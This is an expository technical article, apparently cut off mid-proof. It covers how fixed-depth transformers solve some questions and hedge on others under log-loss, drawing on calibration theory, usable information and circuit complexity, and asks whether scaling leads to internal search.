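# Solving easy questions and hedging hard ones: what fixed-depth networks learn to do, and whether it leads them to internal search

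## What does it mean for a network to solve some questions and hedge on others?

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. Engineers fix the number of layers, called the depth, before training, which limits how many dependent steps the network can carry out before it answers. Some questions need more steps than that. One hypothesis is that a network trained to predict learns to put most of its probability on one answer when it can solve the question within its depth, and to spread its probability over the possible answers when it can't. Under this hypothesis, networks solve more questions as they grow, and this may eventually lead them to search through possibilities internally.

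Multiplication in a group is a clean example. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements into another element of the set. The group A5 has sixty elements, which can be pictured as the sixty rotations that leave a twenty-sided die filling the same space. The product of a list of elements is the single rotation that results from performing them all in order. A network asked for the product of three elements has two multiplications to do. For 300 elements it has 299, which take nine successive rounds if it multiplies neighbours in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on. Both questions have the same form and the same sixty possible answers.

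In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the design behind today's language models, to answer such questions in one forward pass, meaning a single run of the input through all the layers that ends in one probability distribution over the answers. Networks with two layers kept the running product right for about the first 8 elements of a list, those with four layers for about 30, and those with eight layers for about 110. On lists much too long for a network's depth, accuracy fell to one in sixty, the same as guessing. A list of 3 elements is therefore easy even for the smallest of these networks, and a list of 300 is far too long for the largest. A longer list gives a transformer more positions to process in parallel but no extra layers. As Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, the fixed number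 of layers limits the number of computational steps in a forward pass. He, Fan and colleagues call a task serial if shallow computation cannot reach full accuracy on it, however wide the layers.

A task is a whole family of questions, and an instance is one particular list. A network solves an instance when it computes the answer and puts nearly all its probability there. It hedges when it spreads probability over several answers because it cannot compute which is correct. The solved-hedged boundary separates the instances a given network solves from those on which it hedges.

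Training adjusts the network to lower a penalty, and for prediction the usual penalty is the log-loss:

loss = −log p(correct answer)

where p(correct answer) is the probability the network gave to the answer that turned out to be right. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.99 on the correct product costs about 0.01. An even spread over all sixty elements costs log 60, or about 4.09, whichever element is correct. The penalty grows without limit as the probability on the correct answer approaches zero.

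A network can also hedge on only part of an answer. He and colleagues ran the same experiment on another group of sixty elements, one that divides into fifteen blocks of four. Given 64 or 128 elements, four-layer networks named the right block at least 99.9% of the time but the right element only about 25% of the time. The networks had worked out the block and were guessing among its four elements. Spreading probability evenly over those four gives a loss of log 4, about 1.39, compared with 4.09 for an even spread over all sixty and nearly zero for a confident correct answer.

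The quality of a hedge depends partly on calibration. A network is calibrated when the answers to which it gives probability p are correct a fraction p of the time. A network can be calibrated without having any skill. For example, one that gave every element a probability of one in sixty on every list would be perfectly calibrated and would solve nothing. Accuracy alone does not show whether a network is calibrated, because a network that is right one time in sixty may be spreading its probability evenly or putting nearly all of it on wrong answers. He and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results show where the networks stop solving questions, but not how they distributed their probability beyond that point.

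A model can get around the depth limit by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that it reads back before it answers. Each piece of text it writes adds another forward pass. When He and colleagues trained four-layer networks to write down the running product after each element, the networks solved lists of every length tried, up to 128, but went back to guessing when filler replaced the chain. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports a milder version of this pattern in a full-size language model, Qwen-32B, using competition-style mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, sorted by the number of equations involved. Without a chain of thought, the model solved 45.5% of the one-equation problems and 15.4% of those with seven or more. With one, it solved between 82% and 88%, however many equations there were. Problems with more equations might be harder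 in other ways too, but then accuracy with the chain should also have fallen. The hypothesis concerns what a network does without this help, inside a single forward pass.

### Three reasons for a spread-out answer

A network may spread its probability across several answers for reasons unrelated to depth. The outcome may be random, like the toss of a fair coin, which nobody can predict however much they know about the coin. Or the evidence may be missing, as when a coin has already landed but is hidden under someone's hand. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the standard names for these, aleatoric uncertainty for randomness and epistemic uncertainty for ignorance that more information could reduce.

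The product of 300 group elements does not fit either description well. It is not random, and the input fully determines it, but the network lacks the computation to work it out. Ordinary text also contains questions of this kind. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, an essay on what text prediction demands, describes a hypothetical web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. To predict what follows a large product, a model would have to factor it. The product already determines the factors, and reading more about prime numbers would not help the model find them.

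Philosophers and computer scientists call this predicament logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (2016) illustrates it with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. An observer who doesn't know the input, perhaps because it depends on an unseen coin toss, is uncertain about an empirical fact. But an observer who knows both the input and the program may still be unsure what the program will output. Standard probability theory can't represent this second kind of uncertainty, because it assumes a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) describes the problem as assigning probabilities to the outputs of computations "too expensive to run".

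*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) proposes a rule for such cases that comes close to describing a hedge. A good reasoner with no knowledge bearing on a logical claim should give it a probability equal to the rate at which similar claims are true. For a random list of 300 elements of A5, that rate is one in sixty for each candidate product. The rule is a standard for how to reason, and the hypothesis is that training will push a network toward meeting it.

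Log-loss does not separate the three reasons. It depends only on the probability given to the correct answer, so a network that gives that answer the same probability gets the same loss whether it is predicting a coin toss or guessing at a product it could not work out. In everyday text the reasons usually mix, which makes it hard to tell why a language model is unsure of its next word. Group products avoid much of this difficulty. The input determines the answer, and a network that multiplies short lists correctly has evidently learned the multiplication table, so not knowing the rule probably does not explain why it fails on long ones.

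### The four claims

The hypothesis combines four claims that need separate evidence:

- (a) The network solves the instances that its depth allows.
- (b) It hedges on the others.
- (c) The solved-hedged boundary moves outward with scale, so that larger networks solve instances on which smaller ones hedged.
- (d) Moving the boundary outward drives the network toward partial internal search.

No single work appears to state all four parts together. They come from different literatures, most of them in a weaker or narrower form.

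The theory of He and colleagues bears on claim (a) by showing that no training method can lift a single forward pass beyond what shallow computation can achieve. Claim (a) also assumes that training will reach this limit, which it did not always do in their experiments. The networks that tracked 8, 30 and 110 elements were trained with the correct running product as a target at every position in the list. Networks trained only on the final answer did no better than guessing, even on lists of eight. This was true even in a group where multiplication amounts to adding hours on a sixty-hour clock, a task that networks trained on the running products solved. In the group with blocks of four, training also failed to produce a shallow method for finding the exact element, although one exists. So claim (a) holds at best for instances where the training signal makes a suitable method findable.

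Claim (b) has support from information theory. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that how random data looks depends on the observer's computing power. A pseudorandom generator, for instance, deterministically stretches a short seed into a long sequence that an observer with limited computing time and no access to the seed cannot distinguish from coin flips. A chaotic system looks only partly random to an observer with limited computing time, who cannot predict its exact state far ahead but can learn how often each kind of state occurs and use that to hedge.

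In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a similar assumption about a trained network. They treat the entropy of its answers, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, as quantifying "uncertainty due to insufficient compute". They use this assumption to argue for a proposed design and do not present it as a measurement. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) comes closer to measuring this uncertainty. A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly, so researchers can read its answer after each loop, and entropy stayed high for more loops when expressions had more operations. The evidence is indirect, since a looped network can go on computing where a fixed-depth one must stop. The harder expressions also went beyond anything in training, so unfamiliarity may account for some of the spread.

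On claim (c), *Constraint-Aware Training* (2026) proves a lower bound on depth. For many kinds of analysis, such as recognising whether a string obeys a formal grammar, the required depth grows with the length of the input. A transformer trained on log-loss must then be deeper to keep its excess loss small on longer inputs. The theorem doesn't establish the other part of claim (c), that larger networks will use their extra depth in practice. The rise from 8 to 30 to 110 elements is direct evidence of that on one task, with generous supervision.

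Claims (a) and (b) together describe what one might call a mixed strategy, in which the network calculates the answer for short lists and falls back on base rates for long ones. In game theory, the term instead means picking moves at random with chosen probabilities. The network need not randomise. The same list always produces the same distribution, which is a forecast of the answer. If a program draws an answer at random from that forecast, it does so after the network has finished.

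Claim (d) differs from the others because it is about how a network arrives at its answers. A network performs internal search if it generates candidates for the instance it is given, evaluates them and uses the result to choose its output. The alternative is a collection of heuristics, learned rules that map features of the input to an answer without examining candidates. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) contains the closest published argument for (d). It argues that sufficiently varied tasks should favour search, because training has to spread its effort over every instance a heuristic must cover, while a search procedure can direct all its effort at the current instance. The argument deals mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, and the paper acknowledges in a footnote that the computation available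 to the learned algorithm limits how much it can search.

That cap matters a good deal for a fixed-depth network. *Searching for Search*, an essay on detecting such processes in transformers, points out that a transformer layer cannot pass information back to itself. A network that needed to evaluate candidates at several successive stages would have to learn the evaluation procedure again in different layers. A reader's comment under a later post, *searching for searching for search*, goes further, arguing that search "is not required to generate a single distribution over next tokens".

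Claim (d) does not follow from the other three. A network could solve the questions its depth allows, hedge on the rest, and solve harder questions with each increase in size, all by fitting longer fixed procedures into its layers. In group multiplication, for example, finding the product of 110 elements instead of 30 takes more multiplication, but the method never requires proposing candidate answers and comparing them. Other tasks, such as finding a path through a maze, may be different, but the case for search there has to rest on something about the task or the training, not only on larger networks solving harder questions.

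The question matters because some safety proposals, such as the Scientist AI of Bengio and colleagues, rely on a trained predictor that contains no goal-directed planning. An earlier paper on the design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), calls its central question-answering network an "inference machine". If improving such a network's predictions also pushed it toward internal search, its designers would need to know what the search was selecting for.

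## Why does training reward hedging when the answer cannot be computed?

Claim (b) predicts that a network will spread its probability over the possible answers to a question it cannot solve. Nobody programs a network to do this, so the behaviour must come from the training loss. Training minimises the average log-loss over many questions, and a network has to make the same forecast for any questions it cannot tell apart, so hedging is the best policy.

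### The best forecast for questions a network cannot tell apart

By its last step, a network has computed various quantities from its input, called features. For a list of three elements of A5, the features can include the product. For a list of 300, they might include the length of the list and the products of some short stretches, but not the overall product. Two lists with the same features get the same output distribution even if their products differ, because the last step uses only the features. Training therefore cannot adjust the distribution for each list separately, only for each group of lists that share features.

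Take one such group. Let f(y) be the fraction of its questions whose correct answer is y, and let q(y) be the probability the network gives to y. Every question with answer y costs −log q(y), so

average loss = −Σ f(y) log q(y)

where Σ means adding up over all the possible answers. Adding and subtracting Σ f(y) log f(y) splits this into two parts:

average loss = −Σ f(y) log f(y) + Σ f(y) log [f(y) / q(y)]

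The part that contains only f is the entropy of the answers in the group, and no choice of q affects it. The part that compares f with q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It is never negative. To see why, note that log t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q(y)/f(y) gives

Σ f(y) log [q(y) / f(y)] ≤ Σ q(y) − Σ f(y) = 1 − 1 = 0

and turning the fraction upside down reverses the sign. The KL divergence is therefore zero when q equals f and positive otherwise. The network does best when it gives each answer the frequency with which that answer is correct among questions with the same features.

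*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) applies the same identity to language models, where the entropy is that of the training text and the KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the text's. For a single yes-or-no outcome, *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) derives the result with calculus. If an answer is right with probability p and the model states probability r, the expected logarithmic score is p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r). Its slope is zero only at r = p, which is the maximum because the curve bends downward everywhere. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. The Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is also proper.

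When the features carry no further information about the product, the best forecast is therefore to give equal probability to all sixty elements, or to the four in a known block. A network can learn either hedge by matching how often each answer occurs in training, without needing to represent its own ignorance.

The derivation shows where the minimum is, but not that training gets there. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) address training itself in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They consider multiplying the probability of every output above some threshold probability by a common factor, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they still sum to one. At a factor of one, the slope of the loss equals, up to its sign, the gap between the total probability the model gives those outputs and how often they occur. If there is a gap, a small change in the factor lowers the loss, so a model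 that can imitate this rescaling cannot be at a minimum. The guarantee is weak, since it covers only one threshold and a model that spreads its probability evenly over all outputs also satisfies it. Still, it suggests that training can easily remove general overconfidence.

### Miscalibration and missing information

The same algebra works for a whole dataset. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, split the expected log-loss of any forecaster into three parts:

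expected loss = miscalibration + missing information + randomness

Miscalibration is the KL divergence between the network's forecast and the distribution of answers when it makes that forecast. Missing information is the information about the answer that the input contains but the forecast doesn't. Randomness is the entropy of the answer given the full input. For group products the randomness is zero, because the list determines the answer, so all of a network's loss on that task comes from miscalibration or missing information.

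Charpentier and Fernandes Machado illustrate the difference with two equally common kinds of input. An event follows one kind 90% of the time and the other 10%. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, since the event occurs half the time overall, but has an average log-loss about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) higher than one who uses the input. Adjusting the stated probabilities afterwards, for example by replacing every 0.9 with 0.7, can remove miscalibration but cannot supply missing information. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that only more informative features can do that, and that the loss then falls by exactly the extra information those features carry about the answer. Extra depth can lower the loss by making such features computable.

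*Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, credits DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) with showing that proper scoring rules in general divide into a calibration part and a part of this second kind. The split is not specific to neural networks.

### An illustration with 1,000 questions

To see how large the incentives are, suppose a network can compute the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions, each with ten equally likely answers.

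If the network puts all its probability on the right answer for each of the 700 questions and spreads it evenly over ten answers for each of the other 300, its loss on each of those 300 is log 10, or 2.30 nats. Its average loss over all 1,000 questions is 0.3 × 2.30 = 0.69 nats.

Now suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.99 to a random guess on each of the 300 hard questions. One guess in ten is right, with a loss of 0.01. When the guess is wrong, the correct answer has a ninth of the remaining 0.01, or about 0.0011, and the loss is 6.80. The average loss is 6.12 over the 300, making the average over all 1,000 questions 1.84. Spreading probability evenly on every question, which requires no knowledge, would give a loss of 2.30, so guessing confidently on the hard questions cancels most of the benefit of solving the easy ones.

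A third network produces the same answers but cannot distinguish the easy questions from the hard ones, so it has to give its candidate answer the same probability every time. That candidate is right on 700 questions by computation and on about 30 of the others by luck, which makes 0.73 the best probability under the frequency rule. The other nine answers get 0.03 each. The average loss is 0.73 × 0.31 + 0.27 × 3.51, or 1.18.

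| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Missing information | Total loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on the candidate answer every time | 0.67 | 1.18 | 1.84 | 73% |
| 0.73 on the candidate answer every time | 0 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 73% |
| Certain on 700, even spread on 300 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 73% |
| Certain on 800, even spread on 200 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 82% |

(The figures are in nats per question and rounded separately. Accuracy counts the most probable answer, with ties broken at random.)

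Lowering the stated probability from 0.99 to 0.73 takes one adjustment that applies to every question. Reducing the loss from 1.18 to 0.69 nats per question requires the network to compute whether its own answer to each question is reliable. This saves 0.49 nats per question without making any answer more accurate, whereas solving 100 more questions saves 0.23. Log-loss therefore rewards a network for recognising hard questions, separately from any reward for solving them. In group multiplication this should be easy to learn, since difficulty depends mostly on the length of the list. In other tasks, recognising a hard question could take nearly as much computation as solving it.

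The saving of 0.23 follows a general rule. For a network that knows which questions it has solved,

saving from moving the boundary = share of instances gained × entropy of the hedge removed

Here that is 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23 nats per question. With sixty possible answers, solving a further 1% of the instances would reduce the loss by 0.041 nats per question. If the network had already narrowed the answer to the right block of four, identifying the exact element in a further 1% would reduce it by only 0.014. In the 1,000-question example, a network that cannot distinguish easy questions from hard ones would gain more than the rule predicts, 0.31 instead of 0.23, because the extra correct answers would let it raise its stated probability from 0.73 to 0.82 on every question.

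The rule also implies that training puts little pressure on a network to solve rare kinds of question. If one prediction in a million is a ten-way question that the network could learn to solve, doing so lowers the average loss by about 0.0000023 nats. The network's limited capacity will probably go to improvements elsewhere, so it may hedge on the rare question indefinitely. Along with the training failures that He and colleagues observed on group products, this is a reason to doubt that networks will solve everything their depth allows.

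### Information that a limited predictor cannot use

Describing a network by its features involves a simplification. The same layers can compute different features depending on their weights, but may not have room for all of them at once. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, avoid the problem by starting from a whole family of predictors, which they call V. For present purposes V could be every network with eight layers. They define the predictive entropy of the answer, given the input, as the lowest expected log-loss that any member of V can reach:

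H_V(answer | input) = lowest expected value of −log p(correct answer) over predictors in V

The usable information, also called V-information, is how much access to the input helps:

usable information = H_V(answer) − H_V(answer | input)

where H_V(answer) is the lowest loss possible without seeing the input. If V contains every possible function, these become the standard quantities that Claude Shannon defined in the 1940s, which assume unlimited computation. In the 1,000-question example each input contains 2.30 nats of Shannon information about its answer, enough to settle it completely. If the network that solves 700 and hedges on 300 is the best in its family, only 1.61 of those nats are usable on average.

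*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes a version of this measure for single instances. It can be negative, meaning that the predictor would have done better to ignore the input. The network that always gives its candidate a probability of 0.73 gains 1.99 nats from the input on each question it gets right and loses 1.20 on each one it gets wrong. A network that recognises hard questions gains 2.30 nats on each one it solves and nothing on the rest.

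Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging a family of networks can never raise its lowest achievable loss. So if deeper networks can reproduce everything shallower ones compute, for instance by passing values unchanged through the extra layers, their lowest achievable loss is no higher. They don't prove that the loss will fall by any particular amount or that training will find the better network.

Usable information also differs from Shannon's in that computation can create it. Under Shannon's definition, processing a message can never add information about something else. With unlimited computation, for example, one could fully recover a text encrypted with RSA from the encrypted version and the public encryption key. But an ordinary language-processing model can use the decrypted text and gets almost nothing from the encrypted text, so decryption increases the usable information. A chain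 of thought can do something similar for a fixed-depth network. The running product after 200 elements contains no information that wasn't already in the list, but a network that can read it has only 100 elements left to multiply.

### How a determined answer can look random

Finzi and colleagues define a related quantity, time-bounded entropy, by limiting running time and also charging for complexity. Consider all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. Among these, choose the program P that minimises

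length of P in bits + expected log-loss of P in bits

The expected log-loss of the chosen program is the time-bounded entropy of the data, the part that remains unpredictable within the time limit. Finzi and colleagues call the program's length epiplexity, a measure of how much structure there is to learn. For questions and answers, they use a conditional version in which the program takes the question as input and the loss counts only the answer.

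They suggest in a footnote that, instead of limiting time, one could allow only the models that a given training procedure can reach with a given architecture. That choice would suit the group-product experiments, where training failed to find a shallow method that exists. An answer that the network could represent but never learns to compute would then count as unpredictable for that network.

Time-bounded entropy can differ greatly from Shannon entropy, as pseudorandom generators show. Suppose a generator stretches a secret seed of 128 random bits into a million bits, so that it has at most 2^128 possible outputs. A predictor with unlimited time could try every seed, discard those that did not match the bits so far, and use the remaining seeds to predict the next bit. Its total expected loss over the million bits would be at most 128 bits, and once only one seed was left, it would predict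 the rest with certainty. Most of the sequence is therefore determined by the bits that came before.

A predictor with limited time cannot do this. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that if no polynomial-time test (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length) can tell the output from coin flips, then no polynomial-time predictor can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance, and vice versa. Such a predictor does best by giving each value a probability of one half, for a loss of one bit per prediction and about a million bits in total.

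Finzi and colleagues prove more generally that when a generator stretches k bits into n, the output's time-bounded entropy for polynomial-time observers is greater than n − 2 − nε and at most n + c, while its Shannon entropy is only k. Here ε is the largest advantage any polynomial-time test can have over guessing, and c is a constant. The epiplexity stays close to a constant, because a very short program can give every bit a probability of one half, and a longer one would gain almost nothing. These results describe what happens as the seed grows, so the figures of 128 and a million are only an illustration.

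The argument assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe this, but it has not been proved. For networks of fixed depth, a weaker assumption could be enough. Finzi and colleagues point to cryptographic work on observers limited by circuit depth rather than polynomial time, and suggest that gaps between fixed and variable depth may matter more for machine learning. Data could then look random to a shallow network even if a somewhat deeper network, or the same network with a chain of thought, could predict it.

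Hu and Vadhan (2025), in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, describe the ideal hedge for a predictor of this kind precisely. When questions have a moderate number of possible answers, the efficient predictor with the lowest KL divergence from the true answers matches the most random distribution that no efficient test can distinguish from them. An ideal hedge therefore includes every regularity that a limited observer could detect and is otherwise as spread out as possible. The networks that named the right block and made a one-in-four guess at the element would fit this description if their probabilities within the block were even. The exact theorem gives the predictor somewhat more computation than the tests and concerns polynomial-time algorithms in general, so applying it to fixed-depth networks is an analogy.

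The order of the data can also force a predictor to hedge. Mazor and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, there are data that an efficient program can compress perfectly but on which every efficient next-token predictor has an excess loss that grows at least in proportion to the length of the data. A compressor can read a whole document before it writes anything, whereas a predictor must assign probabilities for each token using only the preceding ones. On the web page that lists products of primes before their factors, a left-to-right predictor has to factor each product. A compressor could avoid this by storing only the factors and multiplying them to recreate the products. If the page listed the factors first, the predictor would only have to multiply too.

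### Why a reward for correct answers does not produce hedging

Developers first train language models to predict text, using log-loss, and then often train them further by reinforcement learning. A common reward in this later stage is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model draws its answer from the distribution q,

expected reward = Σ f(y) q(y)

This is a weighted average of the frequencies f(y), so it is highest when all the weight is on the most common answer. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on a looped decision model, says that such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability".

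Under a reward for accuracy, every distribution has the same expected reward of 0.10 on the 300 questions where all ten answers are equally likely, so a confident guess is not penalised. If the features favour one answer even slightly, making it correct 11% of the time, the network maximises its expected reward by putting all its probability on that answer, which raises the reward from 0.10 to 0.11. Under log-loss, putting 0.99 on the same answer would give an expected loss of about 6.05 nats, compared with 2.30 for an even spread. The three networks in the table that solve 700 questions all have an accuracy of 73%, so an accuracy reward does not favour the one that hedges. It does still favour solving more questions, since the fourth network reaches 82%. Accuracy rewards could therefore lead a network to solve more questions while leaving it overconfident on the rest, as *Narrow Decision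 Models* (2026) also predicts for this kind of training.

Adding "I don't know" as a possible answer doesn't discourage guessing if it scores zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading the best guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds t. With t at 0.5, the penalty is one point, and a random guess among ten answers scores −0.8 points on average, compared with zero for abstaining.

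Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained a language model with seven billion parameters to write out its reasoning, answer a question and state its confidence. The 20,000 training questions required combining facts from several paragraphs, and most had some of the relevant paragraphs removed. When the reward depended only on correctness, the model got 63.0% of the answers right. Its calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, was 0.37, as one would expect from a model that is nearly always certain and wrong 37% of the time. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. When they subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward, accuracy was about the same, at 62.1%, and the calibration error fell to 0.03.

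Much of the uncertainty in that experiment came from missing evidence, and the models could use a chain of thought, so the experiment does not test what happens when a single forward pass has too few layers to compute the answer. But the scoring argument applies whatever makes the answer uncertain.

A smaller change can also make a correctness reward favour calibrated forecasts. *SanSi* subtracts from the reward the probability the model gave to the answer it sampled. An answer that is right 10% of the time then receives zero on average if the model gave it a probability of 0.1, and −0.89 if the model gave it 0.99. On average, training with this reward follows the slope of the Brier score. In three runs, the calibration error was between 0.064 and 0.093, compared with 0.079 to 0.100 for ordinary supervised training, and accuracy was similar.

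Using log-loss as the penalty in a reward of this kind can favor an answer that is certainly wrong over the best available one. Damani and colleagues point out that log-loss has no upper limit, so it can outweigh the reward for being correct. Suppose the best available answer has a 10% chance of being right. Giving it with an honest confidence of 0.1 earns 0.1 for correctness and loses about 0.33 in expected log-loss, for a total of −0.23. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with a confidence of zero, scores zero, which is better. With a Brier penalty, the honest answer totals 0.01 and scores higher than the wrong one. The problem arises because the model chooses which answer its confidence refers to. It has no such choice in text prediction, where the loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

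## How much can one forward pass compute?

Log-loss rewards a network for every question it learns to solve, but a single forward pass can do only a limited amount of computation. Computer scientists study this limit by translating the network into a circuit, a model of computation in which simple gates pass bits to one another. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. The size of a circuit is its number of gates.

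### A forward pass as a shallow circuit

A transformer layer performs two operations at each input position. First, an attention step compares the position with others and takes a weighted average of the information stored at those positions. Then a small feed-forward network transforms the result. Only the average involves the whole input, because it adds up as many numbers as there are positions.

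Circuits of majority gates can add up many numbers using a fixed number of gate levels. A majority gate takes any number of bits and outputs 1 if more than half of them are 1. Adding some constant bits to its input turns it into a test of whether at least k of the n bits are 1. With one such gate for each k, all working in parallel, a circuit can count the 1s in a single level, and a few more levels extend this to adding up many numbers. Each transformer layer therefore corresponds to a fixed number of gate levels, however long the input.

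TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, built from AND, OR, NOT and majority gates with any number of inputs. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one forward pass of a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0, provided that the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that transformers with constant precision stay within AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. AC0 circuits provably cannot compute parity, which is whether the number of 1s in a string is odd. On parity, trained networks behave more like the TC0 model. When He and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on it, 15 of 18 runs reached at least 99.7% accuracy.

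TC0 includes sorting, multiplication and division, but probably not multiplying long lists of elements of A5. Multiplying in pairs takes a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the list's length, which puts the problem in a class called NC1. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that multiplication in A5 is as hard as any problem in NC1. If TC0 included this problem, TC0 and NC1 would therefore be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it.

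The same barrier applies to other problems, including working out whether a long formula of ANDs, ORs and NOTs is true. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) extends the result to questions built from sub-questions, such as which US state's highest mountain is the lowest. It proves that no constant-depth transformer can answer every such question unless TC0 equals NC1. But L − 1 layers are enough for any question whose tree of sub-questions has depth L, because the network can answer one level of the tree per layer.

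### The doubling trick

These impossibility results describe what happens as inputs grow without limit while the depth stays fixed. They don't rule out success at any particular length, since a large enough circuit could store the answer to every input of that length. Locating the boundary between the questions a network solves and those it hedges requires knowing how long an input a network of a given depth can handle.

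For many problems the answer is exponential in the depth, because a network can double the length it has dealt with at each layer. In group multiplication, every position starts with its own element. In the first layer, each position fetches the element just before it and multiplies the two. In the second, it fetches the result from two positions back, which gives it the product of the last four elements. In general,

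P(t, ℓ) = P(t − 2^(ℓ−1), ℓ − 1) · P(t, ℓ − 1)

where P(t, ℓ) is the product held at position t after ℓ layers. It covers the last 2^ℓ elements, or the whole list up to t if that is shorter. Ten layers would cover 1,024 elements, and every position would have its own running product. A construction in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) composes k permutations exactly in log₂ k + 1 layers.

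The trick works only if the steps can be grouped in any way, so that (ab)(cd) equals ((ab)c)d, and if the combined effect of many steps takes up no more space than the effect of one. For example, the product of a thousand rotations in A5 is still one of the group's sixty rotations.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) applies the trick to two general problems. One is recognising regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check by reading from left to right. A5 multiplication is an example, with the running product as the state. The other is graph connectivity, or whether a path connects two nodes of a network. The transformer first records which pairs of nodes are directly linked. Two nodes are then within two links of each other if some third node is linked to both, within four if some third node is within two of both,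 and so on.

Their constructions need 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for strings of n symbols and 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 for graphs of n nodes, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. 32 layers, the depth of a small language model such as OLMo 7B, are enough for strings of up to 64 symbols and graphs of up to 128 nodes. 80 layers are enough for about 262,000 symbols and 2.1 billion nodes. The paper gives 107 and 440,000 for strings because it leaves out the rounding. The constructions prove that suitable weights exist but don't show that training will find them.

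Training sometimes finds the trick. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task in which the network finds the previous occurrence of a symbol, moves to the symbol after it, and repeats this k times. They prove that ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. In their experiments, networks with four layers learned up to 4 hops, those with five layers up to 8, and those with six up to 16. They also prove, assuming a standard conjecture about parallel computing, that networks of limited width need a depth at least proportional to log k, so the number of hops they can perform grows at most exponentially with depth.

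In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked for the doubling trick inside language models. They fine-tuned Pythia models to report the order of three or five objects after each of 100 reshufflings. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the current order from each layer's activations. The share of positions where the probes succeeded grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer, as expected if the models used doubling. Overwriting parts of the activations gave a matching pattern, and they found no sign that the models applied the reshufflings one at a time.

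Some problems, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit, do not seem to allow doubling. Each gate in a circuit may depend on many earlier ones, and the combined effect of several steps can be much more complicated than that of a single step. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that even transformers whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length cannot solve this problem unless NC equals P, and these two complexity classes are widely believed to differ. On such tasks, each added layer may let a network compute only a few more steps, so the boundary would move outward much more slowly.

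### The ceiling of a task

To describe how much of a task is out of reach, He and colleagues define its ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can achieve on it, averaged over the inputs. Shallow means within TC0, with the depth and the rate of growth in size fixed in advance to rule out lookup tables. They then distinguish three degrees of seriality:

- A task is inherently serial if no family of shallow circuits gets every input right.
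- It is average-case serial if every shallow circuit fails on at least some fixed fraction of the inputs once they are long enough.
- It is maximally serial if no shallow circuit does noticeably better than guessing on long inputs.

A shallow circuit's accuracy depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose nearly every list of A5 elements contains at most three rotations other than the identity, the rotation that changes nothing. The task is still inherently serial, because no shallow circuit can handle every possible list. But a shallow circuit can pick out those rotations and multiply them, so its accuracy approaches 100%. High accuracy on a hard task may therefore only show that most instances were easy.

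On uniformly random lists, multiplication in A5 is maximally serial if TC0 and NC1 differ. The proof works by disguising one list as another. Take any list g₁, …, gₙ, choose random elements h₀, …, hₙ, and replace each gᵢ by

hᵢ₋₁⁻¹ gᵢ hᵢ

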